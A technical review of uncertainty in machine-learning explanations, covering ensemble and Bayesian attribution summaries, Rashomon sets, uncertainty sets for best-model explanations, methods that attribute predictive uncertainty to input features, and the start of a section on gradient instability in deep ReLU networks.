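The pixels that the intersection map marks as positive are almost always on the digit, but the map misses most of the digit and ranks pixels much worse than chance. A probable reason is that relevance varies most between networks on the digit, and a pixel with widely varying relevance has a low 5th percentile and a high 95th. If so, the union map's good ranking partly reflects disagreement between networks rather than agreement on which pixels are important.

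How conservative the intersection map is also depends on how one samples the networks. With Laplace samples, only 78 per cent of the map's relevance fell on the digit, compared with 85 per cent for an ordinary explanation of the same network.

### Two models that agree on the prediction

Take again the case in which x₁ equals x₂ in every training example, and let the correct output be their common value. Model A computes f(x) = x₁ and model B computes f(x) = x₂, so at the input (1, 1) both predict 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, so the choice of method plays no part in what follows. If A and B are equally probable, the usual summaries are:

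| Summary | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Intersection (5th percentile) | 0 | 0 |
| Union (95th percentile) | 1 | 1 |
| 90 per cent interval | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The average attribution correctly explains the average of the two models, (x₁ + x₂)/2, but neither A nor B. Bykov and colleagues prove a general version of this for ReLU networks. With the gradient, integrated gradients and the simplest form of LRP, the average of the attributions equals the attribution of the average prediction at almost every input. The average map is therefore correct for someone who deploys the averaged ensemble, but off by half for someone who deploys only A.

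Each model uses exactly one of the two features, but the intersection map suggests that neither matters and the union map suggests that both do. The intervals don't show this pattern either, because they would be identical if the two attributions varied independently, in which case a quarter of the models would use neither feature and a quarter would use both. The covariance between the attributions distinguishes the two cases, since it is −0.25 for A and B and zero in the independent case. A larger ensemble would not help, because every number in the table is already exact.

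Clustering the sampled explanations keeps this information. For A and B, it would give two groups of equal size, one at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1). Bykov and colleagues clustered explanations of a single picture of trousers, sampled from a small network with dropout, and found seven groups. They propose reading each group's average as one strategy and its size as that strategy's strength. These groups are more informative than a percentile map, although their number depends on the clustering settings.

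### First-order propagation

Sampling is expensive, and for small weight changes there is an analytical shortcut. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the explanation with respect to the weights, Jᵢⱼ = ∂eᵢ/∂Wⱼ. A small change ΔW moves the explanation by approximately J ΔW, so if the weights have covariance Σ, the explanation has covariance

Σₑ ≈ J Σ Jᵀ

Chiaburu and colleagues condense this matrix into one score, the mean uncertainty in the explanation:

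MUE = Tr(Σₑ) / (m‖e‖²)

The trace Tr adds up the variances of the m attributions, and dividing by the squared length of the original explanation makes different methods comparable. The formula was compared with simulation for five attribution methods on two small networks, one that classified handwritten digits and one that predicted cars' fuel consumption. For changes to the weights, the formula and simulation agreed for every method at every noise level. For changes to the input, some gradient methods departed from the formula because the slope of a ReLU network changes abruptly where its linear pieces meet.

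The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because they perturbed only the last layer's weights, 640 in one network and 64 in the other. A network's raw output score is linear in these weights. If the explanation method is linear in the model, as integrated gradients is, its attribution of that score is also linear in these weights, so a first-order formula is exact. Changing earlier layers would be a much harder test. It would also require a lot of computation with their implementation, which estimates J by changing one weight at a time and recomputing the explanation.

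The choice of Σ matters more than the linear approximation. Take all models of the form f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with independent standard normal priors on the two weights, and again let x₁ equal x₂ throughout training. The data then determine the sum w₁ + w₂ and carry no information about the difference w₁ − w₂. With k for the sum of the squared x₁ values divided by the noise variance, the posterior variance of each weight is (1 + k)/(1 + 2k) and their covariance is −k/(1 + 2k). At (1, 1), the attributions are the weights themselves, so J is the identity matrix and the formula is exact. For k = 100:

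| Weight covariance used | Standard deviation of each attribution | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.71 | −0.99 |
| Diagonal Laplace approximation | 0.10 | 0 |

The diagonal Laplace approximation is popular for large networks because it stores one number per weight instead of one per pair of weights. It measures how the loss changes when one weight moves and the others stay fixed. Here, both weights appear well determined because moving either alone worsens the fit, even though moving them in opposite directions does not change it. The resulting error bars are seven times too narrow.

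Chiaburu and colleagues add independent, equal-sized noise to each weight, which also ignores such trade-offs. MUE uses only the trace, so it is 0.5 for models A and B (taken around their average) and would still be 0.5 if the two attributions were independent.

### Which networks, and how many

*A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats all these procedures as one operation with three interchangeable parts: a way of sampling networks, an explainer, and a summary of the resulting explanations. The summaries include the average, variance, percentiles and agreement sets, which contain the features whose relevance exceeds a threshold in a required share of the networks.

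Their framework separates two errors that are easy to confuse. Let P be the distribution of explanations under the exact posterior and Q the one under the substitute. If attributions lie between 0 and 1 and there are n features, the average over S sampled networks is, with probability 1 − δ, within

W₁(P, Q) + √(ln(2n/δ)/(2S))

of the exact average for every feature at once. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance by which one would have to move the explanations in Q to turn it into P. Sampling more networks shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone. For a signal with 640 time points, δ = 0.05 and an ensemble of five, the second term is 1.01, which is more than the entire range of the attributions. Getting it down to 0.1 would take 508 networks. This is a worst-case bound and the actual error is usually smaller, but it gives no support to error bars from five networks.

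When the explainer is also random, the total variance of an attribution comes partly from the network and partly from the explainer's own sampling. Separating the two requires several runs of the explainer on each network. With one LIME run per network, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, some of the apparent disagreement between networks may be LIME's sampling error.

The framework was tested on simulated voltage signals with 15 kinds of disturbance, where the simulation records exactly when each disturbance occurs. In eight of the classes, the disturbance fills nearly the whole signal, so almost any explanation scores well. On the other seven, the overlap between the highest-ranked time points and the true disturbance was 0.257 for occlusion on a single network and 0.299 for the average over an ensemble of five. Laplace and dropout samples gave 0.257 and 0.252, so neither improved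 on the single network. The ensemble did worse than the single network on two of the seven classes, and it came last when the measure was the share of relevance inside the disturbance. Averaging over networks can evidently improve an explanation, but the improvement was small and depended on the class and the measure.

They used a diagonal Laplace approximation and multiplied its curvature estimate by 1.75 × 10¹⁰ so that the confidence of the sampled predictions matched the observed accuracy. Tuning the spread of predictions does not necessarily give the right spread of explanations, since A and B give the same prediction but completely different attributions.

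In another check by Chen and colleagues, intervals built from some samples contained further samples from the same method at close to the expected rate. For an ensemble, the expected rate can be found by counting. If S + 1 networks come from the same training procedure, the chance that the last one's attribution for a given feature lies between the smallest and largest of the other S is (S − 1)/(S + 1). This is 67 per cent when S is 5 and reaches 95 per cent when S is 39. Intervals that pass this check predict what another training run would give, which may differ noticeably from the best-model explanation.

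### Uncertainty sets for the best model

*But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) gives three ways to construct sets that contain the best-model explanation with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. All three assume that the model class includes the true relationship between inputs and outputs. If it does not, the target becomes the explanation of the best model within the class.

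The frequentist construction starts from a bound εₙ on the difference between any model's average loss on n training examples and its expected loss. Such bounds hold with high probability for sufficiently simple model classes. When the bound holds, the training loss of the best model, the one with the lowest expected loss, is at most εₙ above its expected loss. That expected loss is no higher than that of the model with the lowest training loss, whose expected loss is at most εₙ above its training loss. The best model's training loss is therefore within 2εₙ of the lowest achievable, so the set of explanations from all models within that range includes the best model's explanation.

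To find the ends of the interval, Marx and colleagues train models on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the attribution itself, which pushes the attribution as low or as high as the loss allows. For deep networks, this search can stop short of the true extremes. The interval is then too narrow and understates the uncertainty, so the guarantee fails.

The Bayesian construction samples models from the exact posterior, explains each, and takes percentiles. For networks without an exact posterior, they adapt conformal prediction, a technique that calibrates intervals on cases with known answers. Nobody knows the true explanation for a real dataset, so they manufacture cases:

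1. Draw a model from the prior and treat it as the truth.
2. Use it to generate new labels for the real inputs.
3. Train a fresh model on those labels and record the distance between its explanation and that of the "true" model.
4. After 100 repetitions, take the 96th smallest distance as the radius of the set around the explanation of the actual trained model.

The resulting 95 per cent guarantee holds on average over models and datasets drawn from the prior, but not necessarily for the dataset at hand.

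They tested the constructions on linear models with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. They compared the constructions with the common practice of refitting the model many times and taking the range of its explanations. The explanation was each feature's average absolute Shapley value, and the intended coverage was 95 per cent.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
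| Refitting | 51% | 0.25 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |

The poor result for refitting is relevant to ensembles in general. The refits used ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so tends to split the credit between two nearly identical features. The refitted models then agree with one another even when the true model uses only one of those features. An ensemble of deep networks could have the same problem. Its members share the biases of the training procedure, and their agreement may come from those biases instead of the data.

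The Bayesian and conformal sets depend on the prior. When the true models came from a distribution with a different mean, coverage fell to 75 per cent for the Bayesian sets and rose to 99 per cent for the conformal sets.

For deep networks, the only evidence is the width of the intervals. Marx and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 10, 100 and 1,000 handwritten digits and computed conformal intervals for Deep SHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP for neural networks. The intervals narrowed quickly with more examples, and their width was negligible by 10,000. They used two priors, one with independent Gaussian weights and one centred on a partly trained network, and caution that the guarantee holds only relative to the prior. The true explanations for these digits are unknown, so the narrow intervals may be right, or the prior may have produced calibration problems that were too easy.

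They also applied the method to eight tabular datasets, using networks with two hidden layers. On the fuel-consumption data, engine displacement, horsepower and weight were clearly important, with little uncertainty. On a protein dataset, the intervals were too wide to rank the features, possibly because competing models relied on different ones. The method in this form is impractical for very large networks because it requires about a hundred additional training runs.

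### Sets of equally accurate models

Another line of work avoids priors and considers all models whose loss is within ε of the minimum. This collection is called a Rashomon set, after the effect that the statistician Leo Breiman described in 2001. It closely resembles the frequentist construction, except that the analyst picks ε instead of deriving it from a theorem. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) describes Fisher, Rudin and Dominici's model class reliance, which measures how much a feature's importance varies within a class of models.

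Researchers can't enumerate the Rashomon set for deep networks, so they train many networks and keep the accurate ones. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks for each of four conditions, varying the starting weights, the order of the training data, the dropout pattern, or all three. They then compared the highest-ranked features of pairs of accurate networks that predicted the same class for an input. On three tabular datasets, networks with different starting weights generally agreed least, and varying all three factors reduced agreement only slightly further. An ensemble whose members share starting weights would therefore understate the uncertainty. The conditions differed less for images, but the image networks also had a different architecture, so the type of data may not be the reason.

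On the tabular data, networks with different starting weights varied more in accuracy and so formed the smaller Rashomon sets, but their explanations disagreed more. The number of accurate models found is therefore a poor guide to how uncertain the explanation is. Apicella and colleagues recommend that anyone who averages attributions across models also report the standard deviation of those attributions, or how often each feature ranks near the top.

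*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can simultaneously match the model's own attributions, stay the same after retraining, and rank every pair of features. If two equally good models order a pair of features in opposite ways, a ranking that matches both would have to put each feature above the other. One can either explain a single model and accept that the order may reverse after retraining, or average over an ensemble and report a tie. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had rankings that were unstable in this way.

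Caraker and colleagues also give a formula for the number of models needed to tell which of two features is more important, 2.71σ²/Δ², where Δ is the true gap in average importance and σ is that gap's standard deviation across training runs. When Δ is one-third of σ, the formula gives 25 models. When Δ is zero, no number of models is enough, and a tie is the right answer. A tie between x₁ and x₂ means that the data cannot determine which one a model will use, but a reader could take it to mean that the model uses both equally.

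### The objection from the deployed model

When someone is refused a loan, one particular model made that decision. If that model is A, its attribution at (1, 1) is exactly (1, 0). B made no decisions, so reporting an interval from 0 to 1 would make a known fact about A look doubtful. Marx and colleagues grant much of this, since they intend their sets for scientific questions, not audits.

The objection is right for the audit itself, and an average should not replace the deployed model's own attribution. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) gives a further reason. It describes decision policies that verifiably behaved identically in their original environment but had different attributions, and their behaviour diverged when conditions changed. A and B would also diverge at (1, 0), an input that never occurred in training, where A predicts 1 and B predicts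 0. An auditor who wants to anticipate A's mistakes therefore needs A's attribution.

Other equally good models matter when someone draws conclusions that go beyond the deployed model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. If the lender retrains next month and gets model B, advice to the applicant to raise x₁ alone stops working. The applicant might also reasonably object that the stated reason for the refusal depended on a random seed. The trouble comes from merging two kinds of information into one error bar. A report can instead give the deployed model's attribution, with an interval only for sampling error, and state separately how attributions vary among equally good models.

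*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes reducing the problem during training by fixing in advance which concepts exist, how to compute attributions and what counts as absent. Different runs still end with different weights, so this narrows the set of possible explanations but doesn't reduce it to one.

### Better posteriors and joint summaries

Researchers don't yet know whether any computationally feasible substitute for the posterior gives the right distribution of explanations for a large network, and Chen and colleagues list this among the things still to test. They cite work by Izmailov and colleagues that compared the predictions of deep ensembles with those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more exact sampler that needs far more computation. Repeating the comparison with attributions would directly estimate W₁(P, Q) for networks small enough to allow it. For larger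 networks, researchers could add duplicate features to the training data. A good substitute should then produce wide intervals for the duplicates and a strong negative correlation between their attributions. The linear example suggests that diagonal approximations will fail this test.

Even with a perfect posterior, researchers would have to decide how to report it. Marx and colleagues describe intervals for each feature separately, or wider ones that hold for all features together. Both form a box, and for A and B the box includes (0, 0) and (1, 1), which neither model produces. Reporting every covariance isn't practical, since an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 306,936 pairs of pixels and five networks are far too few to estimate them. *UbiQVision* (Dubey, Anžel and colleagues, 2025) makes belief and plausibility maps for SHAP on medical images using Dempster–Shafer theory, which can assign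 belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among the members. Such maps still have to show a reader that two regions are substitutes for each other. A summary would solve the problem if it were short enough to read and people could use it to reliably tell "the model uses one of these two features" from "the model uses both a little", when tested on networks where the experimenters had built in the answer.

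## Explaining why a prediction is uncertain

At (1, 1), models A and B (f(x) = x₁ and f(x) = x₂) agree on the prediction, and only its explanation is uncertain. At (1, 0) they predict 1 and 0, so the prediction is uncertain too. The variance of the two outputs is

u(x) = (x₁ − x₂)²/4

which is 0 at (1, 1) and 0.25 at (1, 0). Explaining this uncertainty, as opposed to putting an error bar on an attribution of f, means either dividing the 0.25 among the features or finding a change to the input that would remove it.

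A data scientist could use such an explanation to find groups that are rare in the training data, and a doctor could use it to decide what to check. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, recommend explaining the uncertainty instead of the prediction whenever the model is unsure, because quirks of training then have a disproportionate effect on explanations of the prediction. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports this reasoning with the finding that SHAP attributed more of the prediction to noise features that the experimenters had added when inputs had high epistemic uncertainty.

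### Counterfactuals that remove the uncertainty

CLUE looks for a similar input on which the model is confident. Simply following the gradient of u downhill can lead to an input that looks like noise to a person but happens to make the model certain. CLUE avoids this by searching only among inputs that a generative model can produce. If g is the decoder of that model, which turns a short code z into an input, CLUE minimises

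u(g(z)) + λ‖g(z) − x₀‖₁

The second term adds up the absolute changes from the original input x₀, weighted by λ. The search starts from the code for x₀ and takes at most 35 gradient steps. The explanation is the difference between the result and x₀.

For A and B, suppose the generative model has learned that x₁ always equals x₂. Every point (t, t) with t between 0 and 1 then has zero variance and is the same distance from the starting point (1, 0). Moving to (0, 0) changes only x₁, moving to (1, 1) changes only x₂, and moving to a point in between changes both. All are valid counterfactuals, so no single one can establish which feature is responsible. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) addresses this by generating a set of counterfactuals within a fixed distance of the original code.

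A counterfactual might also lower u by exploiting a flaw in the model. To check for this, Antorán and colleagues trained a second generative model on real data and treated it as the true source of the data. They trained the predictor on samples from it, so they could compute the true aleatoric uncertainty at any input. They counted an explanation of aleatoric uncertainty as informative only if the true uncertainty fell, and an explanation of epistemic uncertainty only if the predictor's error fell. Over five datasets and both kinds of uncertainty, CLUE had the best trade-off between informativeness and closeness to the input in four of ten comparisons, including both on handwritten digits. A method that masks features was also best in four, all on tabular data.

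In a user study, machine-learning students saw one uncertain case and one certain case, then predicted whether the model would be certain about a third case. They were right 82 per cent of the time when the certain case came from CLUE, 62 per cent when it was chosen at random, and 53 per cent when it came from a gradient step.

CLUE depends heavily on its generative model. A weak one cannot reconstruct unusual details, so merely passing an image through it makes the predictor more confident. The explanation then highlights whatever the generative model failed to reproduce, which may have little to do with why the predictor was uncertain.

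### Attributing variance and entropy

An attribution method can also treat the uncertainty estimate as the output to explain. *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017) split the predictive variance into epistemic and aleatoric parts and took the derivative of each with respect to every feature. For A and B at (1, 0), the derivatives of u are 0.5 and −0.5. They correctly show that lowering x₁ or raising x₂ would reduce the variance of 0.25, but they do not divide it between the two features.

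Another option is to give the network an extra output neuron for the variance of its prediction. Iversen and colleagues add such a neuron to a trained model and apply ordinary attribution methods to it, according to *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026). In *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026), a network predicts both a correction to gyroscope readings and the variance of that correction, and integrated gradients gave the y-axis gyroscope the largest attribution for both outputs. This overlap is plausible because the same feature can drive a prediction and make it uncertain. Schiller and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally large house, whose size largely determines its predicted price but is unlike anything in the training data.

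Entropy is the usual measure of a classifier's uncertainty. *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) proposes UA-Backprop, which can attribute the total uncertainty, or just its epistemic or aleatoric part, to the input pixels. Each of these quantities is a sum over the classes, so every class has its own share. UA-Backprop passes these shares back to the raw class scores and then spreads each one over the pixels according to a gradient map.

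The pixel scores add up exactly to the uncertainty only because UA-Backprop rescales each gradient map to sum to one. A map that gave every pixel the same score could also add up exactly. The scores are also all positive by design, so no pixel can appear to reduce the uncertainty.

The evidence for UA-Backprop therefore has to come from tests. Wang and colleagues blurred up to 2 or 5 per cent of the pixels, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and recorded the largest fall in epistemic uncertainty. Across four image datasets, this fall averaged 61 per cent for UA-Backprop, 58 per cent for a version of integrated gradients that uses blurring, and 39 per cent for CLUE. However, the integrated gradients version did clearly better than UA-Backprop on two of the datasets.

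They also retrained networks on small training sets, using the maps to weight image regions, and average accuracy rose from 48.8 to 51.4 per cent. A pixel with score M was given the weight M(1 − M). Because the scores sum to one, this weight increases with M for all but at most one pixel, so the retrained networks gave the highlighted regions more weight. The gain in accuracy therefore does not show that those regions were misleading the network.

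Shapley values can divide up entropy as well. InfoSHAP, from Watson and colleagues, uses the value function

v(S) = E[H(Y | x_S, X_rest)]

where H is the entropy of the model's predicted distribution for the outcome Y. The features in S keep their observed values, and the average runs over values of the rest. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, show that this can miss an effect when a model predicts several quantities at once. Suppose a model forecasts the temperature at noon and at 1 p.m., each normally distributed with variance 1, and one feature changes only the correlation between them, from 0 to 0.8. The joint entropy falls by −½ ln(1 − 0.8²), or 0.51 nats. Neither hour's own entropy changes, so attributing each hour separately gives the feature a score of zero. Koenen and colleagues therefore attribute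 the joint entropy too.

### The covariance identity

Ensembles allow a more direct decomposition. Suppose that the attributions e₁, …, eₙ for each member add up to that member's output y. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the covariances between its terms, so

Var(y) = Var(Σᵢ eᵢ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ)

with variances and covariances taken across the members. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, propose the whole covariance matrix as the explanation. A diagonal term is the contribution of one feature, and an off-diagonal term is the contribution of a pair. For A and B with baseline (0, 0), the attributions are (x₁, 0) and (0, x₂), which gives:

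| Input | Outputs of A and B | Output variance | Diagonal terms | Sum of off-diagonal terms | Row sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.25, 0 | 0 | 0.25, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | −0.5 | 0, 0 |
| (1, −1) | 1 and −1 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

At (1, 0) the variance comes entirely from the first feature. At (1, 1) the diagonal terms add up to 0.5 and the off-diagonal terms cancel them exactly. Any summary with one score per feature loses information here. The diagonal terms are the same at (1, 1) and (1, −1), although the variance is 0 at the first point and 1 at the second. The row sums, which split each interaction equally between its two features, always add up to the variance, but at (1, 1) they are both 0 even though the models disagree about both features.

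Using the identity also requires choosing a baseline, and the choice changes the result. With (1, 1) as the baseline, the attributions at (1, 0) are (0, 0) for A and (0, −1) for B, so all of the 0.25 now comes from the second feature. Both baselines satisfy x₁ = x₂, as the training data do, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either.

Bley and colleagues tested the method on ensembles of ten networks trained on seven regression datasets. They removed features in order of their scores and measured how quickly the variance fell, using the area under the curve (lower is better). The diagonal terms, computed with LRP, averaged 0.269, compared with 0.284 for the row sums, 0.288 for LRP applied directly to the variance and 0.333 for integrated gradients. Discarding the interactions improved the score, even though the identity does not hold without them. A likely reason, close to the one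 the paper suggests, is that an interaction disappears once either feature is removed, so its score becomes misleading partway through the test.

The comparison with gradient times input supports the same conclusion. Applied to the variance, that method gives 2·Cov(eᵢ, y), which is twice the row sum whenever the attributions add up to the output. It should therefore rank features almost exactly as the row sums do, and the two scored 0.338 and 0.343. The diagonal terms from the same gradients did better, at 0.291, so the improvement came from leaving out the interactions rather than from treating the variance as a second-order quantity.

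The interactions can still help someone study a particular case. In February 2020, during a storm over Germany, an ensemble's forecasts of electricity prices became very uncertain. The matrix showed a strong interaction around midnight between high renewable production and low demand. Bley and colleagues therefore examined the difference between demand and renewable production, and found that, over the whole month, uncertainty was higher when this difference was low. Scores for single features would not have pointed to this difference.

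### Comparing the methods

Most papers test their own method with their own metric. Schiller and colleagues propose a common framework with five properties and eight metrics. Four of the properties come from existing work on ordinary explanations. The fifth, conveyance, is how reliably an increase in uncertainty about a feature shows up in that feature's score. They used the diagonal of the covariance matrix throughout and combined it with several explainers. These are the results for a network that predicts wine quality from 11 features, with dropout supplying the ensemble:

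| Property | Metric | Better | LRP | Integrated gradients | Sampled Shapley values | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Entropy of the scores | lower | 1.722 | 1.704 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
| Consistency | Repeatability (cosine) | higher | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Consistency | Repeatability (rank) | higher | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Faithfulness | Feature flipping | lower | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
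| Stability | Relative input stability | lower | 24.1 | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Conveyance | Relative rank improvement | higher | 0.715 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
| Conveyance | Similarity to linear propagation (cosine) | higher | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.626 | 0.682 |
| Conveyance | Similarity to linear propagation (rank) | higher | 0.875 | 0.899 | 0.041 | 0.156 |

Sampled Shapley values have the best stability and nearly the best cosine repeatability, yet two runs rank the features in unrelated orders. Their entropy is 2.378, close to the maximum of ln 11, or 2.398, for 11 features, so every feature gets almost the same score. Two nearly uniform lists always have a high cosine similarity, and a nearly uniform list hardly changes when the input does. Anyone who looked only at those two metrics would choose a method whose ranking is close to random.

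The poor ranking is to be expected, because LIME and sampled Shapley values add their own sampling error to the disagreement between networks. A feature whose attribution is hard to estimate then looks like a source of the model's uncertainty.

Relative rank improvement also needs careful interpretation, because it weights drops in rank more heavily than gains. The experimenters moved one feature four standard deviations above its mean and divided the number of places it gained by its original rank. A move from fifth place to first scores 0.8, but a move from first to fifth scores −4. With 11 features, purely random ranks would average about −0.65, so a negative average does not mean that features usually moved down. The negative scores that all the methods had on handwritten digits are hard to interpret for the same reason.

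The other conveyance metric compares the scores with the first-order propagation formula of Chiaburu and colleagues. It was close to 1 for LRP and gradient methods when the ensemble was made by randomly dropping weights instead of units. But Schiller and colleagues dropped weights only in the last layer, so this agreement is as unsurprising as it was in Chiaburu and colleagues' own test. Across individual wine samples, the two conveyance metrics were almost uncorrelated.

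Feature flipping, the closest thing to a test of faithfulness, ranked the wine samples similarly across explainers, with an average correlation of 0.82. On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.04. Removing a feature can create an unfamiliar input, which adds uncertainty and makes a good attribution look bad. Schiller and colleagues conclude that no single metric is sufficient, and the table supports this. They used only two small datasets, so the ranking of methods is less secure than that conclusion.

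### When the estimate itself is poor

An attribution can be entirely faithful to u and still be useless if u is a bad measure of uncertainty. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example. It studies random-set classifiers, which are built from language models and can assign probability to a group of answers without dividing it among them. If a model gives 0.1 to answer B, 0.1 to C and 0.8 to "B or C", then the probability of C lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The difference, 0.8, is called the credal width and is used to measure epistemic uncertainty. The paper attributes this width to the words of medical exam questions using expected gradients, a form of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines.

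The attributions found words that affect the width. Blanking the highest-ranked token (a word or part of one) changed the width by 0.038 more than blanking a random token in one model, and by 0.045 more in the other. But the width only weakly predicted errors. A wrong answer had a larger width than a right one 63 per cent of the time for the first model and 60 per cent for the second, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The plain probability of the chosen answer predicted errors better, at 68 and 67 per cent on the same measure.

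Part of the width also comes from how the classifier corrects its outputs. In every prediction that Achara and colleagues checked, some of the intermediate values were negative. The classifier sets these to zero and then usually rescales the rest, so the width for one answer depends on the values for others. For example, if "B or C" and A each have 0.6 before rescaling, the width for C is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. If A's value rises to 0.9 and the value for "B or C" stays the same, the width for C falls to 0.6/1.5 = 0.4.

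Their checks on synthetic questions found two further problems. Using more samples barely changed the ranking of tokens (a correlation of 0.995), but the attributions still missed the total they should add up to by a median of 0.065. In another case, adding a test result to a question reduced the width by 0.479, but the same comparison showed an increase of 0.003 once the two versions of the question had been padded and aligned to the same length, as the method requires. The attributions added up almost perfectly to that increase, so they would have passed a check of completeness alone.

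The division into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty adds a dispute of its own, because the two estimates often measure something other than what their names suggest. A variance neuron usually learns by minimising

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))²/(2σ²(x))

where μ is the prediction and y the true value. For a fixed μ, the best σ² is the expected squared error, which equals the variance of the noise plus the square of the model's own bias. If the noise has variance 0.01 and the prediction is off by 0.3, the neuron should output 0.10. People would call this aleatoric uncertainty, but nine-tenths of it is a mistake that a better model could correct. Sokol and colleagues list a wrong choice of model class as a separate source of uncertainty, and a common one.

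The opposite confusion also occurs. Bley and colleagues used disagreement within an ensemble, which normally represents epistemic uncertainty, to measure the volatility of electricity prices, which is a property of the market. Another difficulty arises with the linear classifier that Sokol and colleagues use as an example, which is confident even far from any data. Its confidence grows with distance from the decision boundary, so an attribution of its uncertainty would show an extreme feature value as reducing the uncertainty, even though an extreme value should be a reason for doubt.

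The distinction is still useful because epistemic uncertainty calls for more examples and aleatoric uncertainty calls for better measurements. But an attribution labelled "epistemic" can only be as good as the estimator that produced the uncertainty value, and most of the tests above assume that value is correct.

### Does acquiring the named feature help?

Medicine offers a good example of what people hope to get from these explanations. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, present egRUE, which adds a decoder to a prediction network. The decoder reconstructs the input from the network's internal features, and large reconstruction errors suggest an unusual patient. Feature j contributes

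|xⱼ − x̂ⱼ| · ωⱼ

to the uncertainty, where x̂ⱼ is the reconstructed value and ωⱼ is the feature's share of the absolute attributions for the prediction. In one case the model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man. The total uncertainty was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the feature "Smoker". An oncologist commented that a yes or no was not enough, and that one would need to know how much he smoked.

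This is the kind of advice that an uncertainty attribution should give, and the estimate behind it is reasonably good. On the lung cancer data, egRUE's uncertainty correlated with the prediction error at 0.69, about the same as plain entropy (0.68). Entropy did better on colorectal cancer, 0.70 to 0.60, and egRUE had the highest correlation on two sets of medical images. But no experiment tested whether adding the amount smoked improved predictions. The example also confuses the two kinds of uncertainty. A high reconstruction error is supposed to indicate an unfamiliar patient, which would be addressed by data from more patients like him, but the oncologist asked for a more detailed measurement.

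The paper's main test of the explanations was to remove the features marked as uncertain and retrain the model. On the colorectal data, the retrained model performed better when the removed features were chosen by egRUE than by a version without ωⱼ. But removing an uninformative feature also leaves performance intact, so the test cannot distinguish features that cause uncertainty from uninformative ones.

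Bley and colleagues came closer to a proper test. They trained an ensemble to classify faces as male or female, leaving out all pictures of people wearing glasses, then fine-tuned it on those pictures. Accuracy rose from 97.9 to 98.2 per cent, and the uncertainty attributed to glasses fell. However, they measured that fall on the 100 pictures with glasses whose uncertainty had dropped the most, and they knew from the start which pictures were missing. A stricter test would use the attribution to choose which pictures to add.

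Models A and B show why that could fail. At (1, 0), the attribution falls on x₁ with one baseline and on x₂ with another, but only examples in which the two features differ can settle which model is right. A useful request would therefore have to involve both features together, and the single-feature scores do not show this. The covariance matrix at (1, 0) does not show it either, because its off-diagonal terms are zero.

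We don't yet know whether any uncertainty attribution can reliably show which data to collect. Watson and colleagues used their Shapley scores to select features, but this is not yet a standard test. To test attributions of aleatoric uncertainty, experimenters could replace some measurements with coarse versions, such as "smoker" for the amount smoked, and use each method to choose which one to restore. For epistemic uncertainty, they could withhold groups of training examples and use the method to choose which group to add. A method would pass if its choices reduced the error on the uncertain inputs more than equally expensive random choices did, and more than choosing the feature with the largest ordinary attribution.

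## Why depth makes gradient explanations unstable

Sampling and retraining change an explanation while the input stays the same. Even with a fixed network and a deterministic explainer, small changes to the input can also change the explanation substantially. This instability is worst for gradient-based methods, and people commonly blame it on the depth of the network. Depth does cause it in plain networks with random weights, but the evidence for trained networks is much more mixed.

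### Folding a line ten times

A ReLU unit is on when its summed input is positive. The network's surface is made of flat pieces that meet where a unit switches on or off. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders.

Extra layers can multiply the pieces very quickly. The standard example is the tent map, which *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) calls the mirror map. On the interval from 0 to 1 it is

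t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

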